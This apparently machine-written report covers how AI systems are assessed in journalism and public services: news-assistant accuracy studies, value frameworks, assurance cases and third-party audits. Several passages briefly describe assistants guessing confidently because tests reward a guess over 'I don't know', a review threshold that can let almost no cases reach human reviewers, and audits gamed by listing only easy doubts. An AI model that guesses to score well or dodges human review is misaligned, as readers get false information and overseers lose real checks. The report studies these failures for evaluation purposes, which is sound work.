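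AI assistants make news easier to get because people can ask a question in their own words and receive a short answer. In the nine-country survey that Abu-Fadel describes, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. But the answers are only useful if they are right, and the easiest way for an assistant to avoid mistakes is to refuse to answer.

The largest study of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing,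 context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

| Share of answers with a significant problem | Overall | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |

Some mistakes were basic. Three of the assistants named Francis when asked who the Pope was, although he had died in April. Copilot named him in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

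The 45% figure combines different kinds of failure. A true answer that links to the wrong page can count as much as one that invents a quotation. On accuracy alone, 20% of answers had a significant problem, and the rate for each assistant was between 18% and 22%. Gemini's poor overall result therefore came mostly from its sourcing. A reader who wants facts and a publisher who wants credit for its work could reasonably rank the four assistants differently.

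The reviewers also had an interest in the results, because they worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, and some of the answers misused their employers' work. This could have influenced judgements such as whether an answer gives enough context, but it is less of a concern for mistakes that are easy to verify, like the one about the Pope.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. This drop was probably real, since the margin of error for the change is roughly 8 points, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Between the rounds, the BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

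There does not seem to have been another round of this research. The EBU said in its press release that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe models that are now far out of date, such as GPT-4o.

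Newer tests have had mixed results. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). This comparison matters because people who stop using an assistant will often use a search engine instead. A month later, RSF found that chatbots were passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

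The conflict between access and accuracy is clearest in how often assistants refuse to answer. They refused 3% of questions in the first BBC study and 0.5% in the second. BBC/EBU also cite a NewsGuard test in which chatbots failed to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, when they also gave more false information. One cause may be the way developers train and test their models. If training and tests penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", guessing is always worthwhile.

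A test could correct this by giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. An assistant should then answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure when it is three points. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much access to give up for accuracy. The penalty could reasonably be higher for a question about polling stations on election day than for one about a football score.

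The test should also include questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how many people died in an earthquake that struck an hour ago. An assistant that gives an exact number should fail, even if the number later turns out to be right.

ChatEurope, a European media project, handles the conflict by having its chatbot answer only from checked news articles. This probably prevents some mistakes, but the chatbot can't answer questions those articles don't cover. A chatbot can also misstate an accurate article. Several mistakes in the broadcasters' study came from assistants that cited a correct source but misstated what it said.

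### Two attempts to make media values assessable

The Dutch public broadcaster VPRO took part in Public Value Benchmarking, a project that helps media organisations choose AI tools. According to VPRO's *Can AI be ethical?*, the assessor scores a tool on nine values. The privacy score, for example, depends on whether the tool complies with the GDPR and whether its makers designed it with privacy in mind. The scores form a diagram of the tool's strengths and weaknesses, with no overall grade or pass/fail result.

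A profile like this doesn't let one value offset another, as an average would, and it leaves the final choice to the newsroom. But because the framework sets no minimum for any value, a tool that broke the GDPR would still get a profile, and a hurried editor could choose it for its accuracy. When VPRO published its account, the project had not yet tested the framework on real tools, so there was no evidence that two assessors would give the same tool the same profile.

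At a festival in Amsterdam, the project also invited visitors to set their own priorities. Each visitor stretched a string across a diagram of values, but the string was too short to give every value the highest score. Many were quick to sacrifice the environment for privacy and humanity, and few prioritised protecting intellectual property.

The string cleverly makes people face a trade-off, which a survey with separate questions often fails to do. But the layout may have influenced the results. Suppose there are nine values round a circle, and a visitor gives two of them the top score and the rest nothing. If the two values are next to each other, the string needs to be about 2.7 times as long as the distance from the centre to the edge. If other values sit between them, it needs to be four times as long. Visitors could therefore give high scores to some pairs of values using less string,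 just because of where the designers had put them. The project could check whether this affected the results by shuffling the values for each visitor.

VALAWAI, a project with about €3.9 million in EU funding, tries to build awareness of values into AI systems. It works on social robots, medical decisions and social media. Its aims for social media include supporting moderation and encouraging users to behave ethically (European Innovation Council).

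Its main social media result so far concerns the immigration debate. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the project's work up to March 2025, reports that the moral values people express allow finer distinctions between viewpoints in this debate. Two people might both want less immigration, one out of loyalty to tradition and the other out of concern for fairness to low-paid workers. The project expects that a platform could use these distinctions to show people opposing views close to their own moral outlook. The person concerned about fairness might then see a post arguing that immigrants deserve fair wages too.

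This could make a diverse feed more relevant, since people may be more willing to read an opposing view that appeals to something they care about. The summary includes no figures for how much better the separation is and no trial in which people read such a feed. The study of party manifestos mentioned earlier also found that measures of moral language disagree with one another.

Matching posts to a person's moral outlook also creates a privacy problem, because the platform has to infer that outlook from what the person writes, which could reveal their politics or religion. The profile would also be very useful to someone who wanted to manipulate them. A platform could instead let people choose a moral outlook to read about, though fewer people would probably use this option.

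### Does outside assessment threaten media independence?

Suppose a government dislikes a newspaper and appoints an assessor to examine the paper's news feed. The governing party has 60% of the seats in parliament but only 35% of the feed's coverage. The assessor applies the participatory theory, compares coverage with seats, and reports that the feed is not diverse enough. The arithmetic is correct and the report looks neutral, but the government has used it to demand more coverage of itself.

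The danger remains even if assessment is voluntary. If public funders or advertisers ask for a good diversity score, a small outlet may change its coverage to get one. A newspaper that exists to expose corruption or speak for one minority would be under particular pressure, because it contributes to pluralism by not being balanced itself.

One reply is that an assessor can check whether a feed does what the newsroom says it should do. If the newspaper has publicly chosen the deliberative theory, the assessor measures how far the feed is from giving each viewpoint equal space, and doesn't ask whether another theory would be better. This protects editorial freedom fairly well. Its weakness is that a newspaper can choose an easy target, such as giving readers whatever they click on, though it would have to say so publicly and its readers could judge the choice.

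Defenders of assessment also point out that technology companies, as well as governments, can threaten independence. In a keynote summarised in AlgoSoc's *The Future of Public Values in the Algorithmic Society* (2025), Helberger described technology executives who want newsrooms to adopt AI quickly for efficiency, and editors who want to go slowly to protect professional values. She considers it risky to leave values to technology companies. An editor who buys a recommender usually can't see how it ranks stories. An outside test could show that it ranks foreign news low, which would give the editor more control over the front page.

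The Paris Charter supports this reply. It asks for independent evaluation of AI systems before journalists use them, involving groups that support journalism. Many journalists therefore seem to object less to outside assessment than to assessment by the state. A press council or a group of newsrooms could appoint the assessors, and the newspaper could give them simulated readers instead of real reading histories, so nobody learns who reads what.

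These replies are persuasive for voluntary tests of a newsroom's own aims, but they would not justify a legal minimum for diversity, because a public authority would then have to choose the theory. The case for compulsory assessment is stronger for very large platforms, which can make thousands of outlets hard to find with one change to their ranking. The DSA requires these platforms to assess risks to public debate, but even it does not prescribe a mix of opinions. Duties such as disclosing deepfakes raise fewer difficulties, because an inspector can check for a label without judging the story.

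## Assurance cases and outside assessment

A newsroom, school or clinic that tests an AI system for several values accumulates results, records and decisions. An assurance case arranges this material as an argument, which makes it easier for outsiders to work out what it shows overall. Under ISO/IEC's international standard *Systems and software engineering*, an assurance case has a top-level claim about the system, an argument that supports it through smaller claims, and the evidence and explicit assumptions on which the argument rests. The standard sets requirements for this structure but not for the quality of the contents, so a case can comply with it and still be unconvincing.

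### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers have used assurance cases for decades to argue that aircraft and other dangerous systems are safe. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has extended the method to values such as fairness and privacy. It calls the claim at the top of a case the goal claim and the smaller claims below it property claims.

According to TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide*, which explains the institute's method, a property claim must be testable, meaning that someone could conceivably find it false. For example, "The app respects privacy" is a goal claim, while "The app stops sending readings within an hour of a withdrawal" is a property claim. Writers of a case can attach three kinds of note to their claims. Context states who uses the system, where, and in which version. A justification explains why a claim belongs in the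 argument. An assumption is something taken to be true without direct evidence.

The argument is the reasoning that justifies moving from the evidence to a claim, according to *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Many assurance cases go wrong at this step. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company that concludes its diagnostic tool is safe to use because it is right about 98% of patients. But suppose the company tested 100 patients, and the two mistakes concerned the only two patients from one group. The tool was then wrong about everyone in that group, so the 98% figure, though accurate, doesn't support the company's conclusion.

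Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an assurance case a defeater, and often write it as a phrase beginning with "unless". In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small drone whose battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They sorted the defeaters they found in published cases into seven categories, including faulty logic, such as concluding that a drone will receive a signal in the air because it does on the ground; changes in operating conditions, such as stronger wind than expected; and weak evidence, such as tests that left out turbulence. They found only ten papers with usable material, so other kinds of defeater probably exist.

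Under the approach in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), when someone raises a doubt, the team must either refute it with evidence or accept it and change the argument or the system. Until then, the doubted claim counts as unsupported, and so does every higher-level claim that depends on it.

### A privacy case for the blood pressure app

Suppose the company behind the alert app wants to show that version 3 respects patients' privacy. This version sends only dangerous readings, and only to clinics the patient has approved. The goal claim is that version 3 respects the privacy of adults who use it on their own phones. Because of that context, the case doesn't cover a couple who share a phone. The results below are invented.

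| Property claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The app sends nothing without the patient's permission | Testers refuse every permission on 50 phones, and the company's log shows no transmissions | Unless another company's software inside the app sends data that the log doesn't record |
| 2. Patients know who receives their readings | 92 of 100 new users answer a quiz correctly | Unless people who found the consent screen confusing skipped the quiz |
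| 3. Patients can share a reading when they want to | 95 of 100 users manage to send one to their doctor | Unless these users were younger than most patients |
| 4. Clinics use the readings only for treatment | Every clinic has signed a contract | Unless staff ignore it |

To resolve the first doubt, the company could record everything that leaves the phones instead of relying on its own log. If it finds that a crash-reporting tool sends patients' codes to another firm, the doubt was justified, and the company has to remove the tool and repeat the test. Until it does, the goal claim has no support, even if patients do well in the quiz.

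The fourth claim has the weakest evidence, because a contract shows what a clinic promised but not what its staff do. A count of how often staff open the readings of people they aren't treating would be much better evidence.

Confidence in the goal also falls as it depends on more claims. If the goal needs all four claims, the claims are independent, and the company is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 81% sure of the goal (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

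Even if all four claims are true, they amount to privacy only if privacy means control, with patients deciding who receives their readings and why. The company therefore has to add this definition as an assumption in the step between the goal and the four claims. No test could show that the definition is false, so it can't be a property claim, but the goal claim depends on it as much as on the logs.

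Someone who thinks privacy means secrecy could accept every result in the table and still reject the goal claim, because readings leave the phone. Someone who prefers contextual integrity would object that the app doesn't alert the clinic when a patient who has refused permission has a dangerous reading. The assurance case can't settle this dispute, but it helps both critics find the exact step they disagree with.

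Calling such a choice an "assumption" may make it seem less contentious than it is. The guide's examples include the assumption that users have received their training, which anyone could check. A choice between conceptions of privacy needs a defence, so the company should add a justification that records who made the choice, why, and who objected. It should also justify the numbers, because if 92 correct answers out of 100 are enough, about 800 of every 10,000 patients may not know who sees their readings.

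A company could also make its case look stronger by listing only doubts that it can easily answer. *Defeater Cards*, a second paper by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), warns that poor documentation makes it possible to game audits this way. It proposes a standard card for each doubt that records who raised it and how, which part of the system it concerns, why it matters, what the team did about it and what risk remains. The cards also keep rebuttals and rejected doubts. For the app, an outsider could then see whether anyone had asked about shared phones, and why the company left them out. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet studied whether other people find them useful.

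### The Turing Institute's platform

The institute developed its method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), with the University of York. A team first considers which ethical goals matter for its project, then acts on them throughout. The records of this work become the evidence for the assurance case. Writing the case only at the end would be harder, because the team would have to reconstruct its reasons from memory.

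The free online platform includes a tool for drawing cases as diagrams, training materials, and a library of public cases and reusable argument patterns, according to TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. Colleagues can comment on a single claim or piece of evidence. The tool also blocks some structural mistakes, though it can't check the quality of the evidence. For example, users can't attach evidence directly to a goal claim, so the company would have to state which property its encryption certificate supports before using it as proof of "privacy".

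Burr and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, and with software for analysing heart images. The Alan Turing Institute has also applied it to mental health technologies, including smartphone apps (*Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*).

A more detailed example comes from air traffic control. The institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, have built a simulation of UK airspace for training and testing AI controllers. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out a case that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They define each of those terms before arguing for anything, and they leave safety, security, explainability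 and most ethical questions for a later case. They don't yet claim to have assured the simulation. So far the case lists the evidence they need and the thresholds it must meet. This is an honest use of the method and probably a good way to plan tests, but it gives little idea of whether a finished case would persuade a regulator.

Burr and colleagues describe a study by Liberati and others of safety cases at several healthcare sites. The cases helped teams to think about risk across a whole care pathway. But they required a lot of time and scarce skills, their quality varied, and they could reveal problems that senior leaders didn't want to hear about, particularly if the leaders might be liable. This reluctance is a reason to ask who should write and check a case.

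### Who should do the assessing?

The provider, the deployer and an independent assessor each have something that the others lack.

| Assessor | Access | Expertise | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, such as the app company | Has the code, data and test results, but sees little of daily use | Knows the software, but perhaps not medicine or teaching | Wants to sell the system |
| Deployer, such as a clinic | Sees daily use and complaints, but often knows only what the provider discloses about the software | Knows its patients or pupils, but can rarely test software | Wants a system that works, but may not want to admit to a bad purchase |
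| Independent party | Sees what the other two allow, unless the law gives it more | Can specialise in testing, but has to learn about each setting | Has no stake in the sale, but may want to be hired again |

Independence is a matter of degree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, notes that even outside auditors may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold, since banning shareholding for everyone could leave too few qualified people. An exam-marking company that picks and pays its own assessor creates the same pressure on a smaller scale, and disclosing the fee would help schools judge the assessor's report.

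Qualified assessors are hard to find as well. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), identifies problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation in the assurance market. The ministry promised a consortium to professionalise the field, a skills framework, work on what information assessors should receive, and an innovation fund. By September 2026 the consortium existed, and BCS, a professional body for computing, chaired it (techUK, *One year on*, 2026).

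Based on the table, different assessors could check different claims in an assurance case. For the alert app, an outside laboratory could check what data leaves the phones, since it needs only a phone to do so and has no reason to overlook the crash-reporting tool. The clinics hold the records that show what staff do with readings. Patients should help choose which conception of privacy to use, because neither the laboratory nor the clinics have special authority on that.

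### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems. They set five requirements for such a procedure:

1. It examines both how people built a system and what resulted.
2. It covers every stage from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone from leaders to affected communities.
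3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. There is evidence that it is usable and effective.

The last requirement is less common than it should be. An earlier review found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence of this kind.

An assessor starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, then interviews those people using prepared questions and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades many aspects of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for process and outcome, and writes a report with one of four overall verdicts. The lowest verdict is that the assessor didn't get enough access to evaluate the system, so a company can't get a better verdict by withholding information.

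In the first pilot, the researchers interviewed four people about a large company's tool for tagging business documents. The company had already abandoned it. One interviewee said the project came from the business's "aggressiveness" in wanting to show that it was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users, and a designer said they had built "something that no one was asking for". The second pilot, with seven interviews, covered a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. One end-user had no way to find out how the system affected people who needed housing. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of early decisions was lost.

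These findings are useful, and an accuracy test would have missed all of them. But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the pilots tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes, which was half of the first requirement. The researchers also interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one end-user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions.

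The researchers found six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance through their own contacts. After a ten-minute presentation, the experts gave the procedure generally good reviews. Some expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgements. Others found the procedure too general or less suitable for general-purpose AI. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for outside assurance. PwC, a large accounting firm that could profit from a market for assurance, sponsored the university centre that funded the research. The results are still worth considering, but a trial by people with no link to the industry would be more convincing.

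Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment should probably have it before anyone has built much. An assessor who had spoken to the tagging tool's future users at that stage could have saved the company most of the cost.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

An outside assessor who gets access still has to know what to ask for. Louise Yorke's *Beyond accuracy* (2026) shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. She had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions into 21 policy topics. Members of parliament had put the questions to the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008, and human coders had already labelled them. Public bodies use AI for similar work, such as finding themes in replies to consultations.

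Yorke compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task. Her default version included descriptions of the topics and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, asked the model to reason step by step, or told it the historical period. All eight agreed with the human coders between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different setups.

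In one of these questions, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the setups filed it under law and crime, while three setups chose social welfare. Both labels are reasonable, but a minister who reads only the totals would see a different problem depending on the setup. The five most common topics were the same under every setup, but under three setups international affairs overtook government operations as the most common.

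When Yorke ran the default version five times without changing anything, any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, compared with 5.0% to 11.6% between the default and each alternative. Part of that gap may come from the provider updating the model, because Yorke did the repeat runs about five months later.

Agreement between setups did not guarantee correctness either. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but all eight setups used the same model, so they can share the same mistake.

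The reported accuracy also depended on which questions Yorke counted. These figures all describe the default version, with exactly the same labels:

| Questions counted | Agreement with human coders |
|---|---|
| All of them | 69.6% |
| Only those on which all eight setups agreed | 79.0% |
| Only those that a review rule did not flag | 83.6% |

If a department required 80% agreement, this version would fail when measured across all the questions but pass when measured on the unflagged ones alone. The figure for unflagged questions might be fair if people checked the flagged ones, but a reader would need to know that 36% of the questions were flagged.

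The review rule was even less stable. It sent a label to a human if the model's score for a topic was below 0.99. Across the eight setups, the share of questions flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, or from about 11 to about 490. The setup that reasoned step by step had the fewest flags, although it disagreed with the human coders on almost a third of the questions. It probably flagged so few because the program read the score at a point in the model's answer that could come before the final label, so the score may not have measured confidence in that label. The result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a department that copied this rule could truthfully say that humans review uncertain cases, even if almost no cases reached a reviewer.

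Yorke then read 37 documents on AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions, to see whether they would reveal such problems. Both sets call for organisations to test and oversee systems, but leave most measures and pass marks unspecified. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but the provisions she cites don't specify how to measure consistency over repeated runs. A guide for public auditors, co-written by the UK's National Audit Office, recommends running the same prompt several times, but sets no limit on how much the answers may disagree. A British testing framework gives a threshold of more than 80% acceptable outputs, but only as an example. None of the passages she compared with her results specifically covers the effect of leaving out disputed cases.

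The two sets of documents also differ in who makes the choices. The UK documents mostly call for public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU leaves much of the testing to providers. A public body that builds a classifier on a purchased model may itself be the provider under the AI Act, so it could choose the measure, set the pass mark and judge the result. Some freedom is reasonable, because a tool for exploring ideas needs less consistency than one that guides spending. Yorke argues that organisations should have to justify how they use this freedom.

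She proposes a short record of the intended use, the exact version and setup, the test cases and any exclusions, the changes in individual labels, the shared errors, the review rule and the person responsible. It would also list what nobody has tested. The record would fit well into an assurance case as evidence, but no one has yet tried it. Her reading of the documents also has limits. She coded them with AI help and checked every entry herself, without a second human coder, and she looked at what the texts require rather than what public bodies do.

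GPT-4o is an old model. Models from December 2026 would probably agree with the human coders more often, and with themselves much more often, so the percentages shouldn't be used to judge a current system. The findings about the documents don't depend on the model, and neither does the basic arithmetic, because equally accurate setups can make mistakes on different cases. If eight setups were each 97% accurate and never erred on the same case, they would disagree on 8 × 3% = 24% of cases. Real setups share many mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but only a test can show by how much. Two versions of an AI exam marker with the same average accuracy could fail different pupils. Better models also can't remove disagreement about questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as the one on the refuge.

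### Whether to use AI at all

A thorough record of how a system performs may not show whether anyone needed the system. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues in *Apply AI*, a short essay from October (2026), that people should ask "Question Zero" before they build or regulate a system: what is the aim, for whom, and is AI the right means?

Dignum criticises the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which promotes an "AI first policy" under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. She accepts that the strategy mentions weighing benefits and risks, but objects that a default in favour of AI makes doubters prove their case, when a legal order based on European values should make the deployer do so. She cites the Dutch child benefit scandal and Robodebt, an Australian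 scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, as examples of automating before understanding the problem.

Supporters of the strategy worry more about Europe using too little AI. EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), a statement by the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, backs the strategy and calls for faster adoption, especially by smaller companies. It presents reliability and trustworthiness as Europe's strengths against competitors that rely on speed and scale. In November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

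Part of the objection has a good answer, because a hospital that considers an AI system and rejects it has still followed the strategy's policy. Doing without AI can also harm people. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those following the standard procedure. A health service that never considered AI would have missed that improvement, and the women affected would not have known whom to blame. The two scandals Dignum cites show how badly automation can go wrong, but because they were chosen as examples of failure, they can't show how often it does.

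Her worry about defaults is still justified. The document-tagging tool in Kim and colleagues' first pilot is a small example of what happens when an organisation starts with the technology. The envoy's deadline might be a reason to invest in European computing, but it doesn't help a head teacher judge whether pupils would learn more with an AI marker. If managers must explain every decision not to use AI, but not every decision to use it, they will probably adopt some systems that nobody needs.

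How much a deployer should have to prove could depend on who would be harmed and whether the harm is reversible. A library can reasonably try a chatbot for a month and ask readers what they think, as long as it protects their data. A school should have evidence before an AI marker affects anyone's grades, since a pupil who loses a university place may not get it back.

Assurance can include part of Question Zero if the assessor starts early enough. The first stage of Kim and colleagues' procedure covers whether AI would bring a net benefit over the current arrangement. Similarly, the company behind the alert app could add a fifth claim to a wider case, that the app gets more emergencies treated in time than the best alternative without AI. The clinic could test this by randomly assigning patients to the app or to a weekly call from a nurse. If the calls worked as well and cost no more, the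 clinic would have little reason to buy the app, however well it protected privacy.
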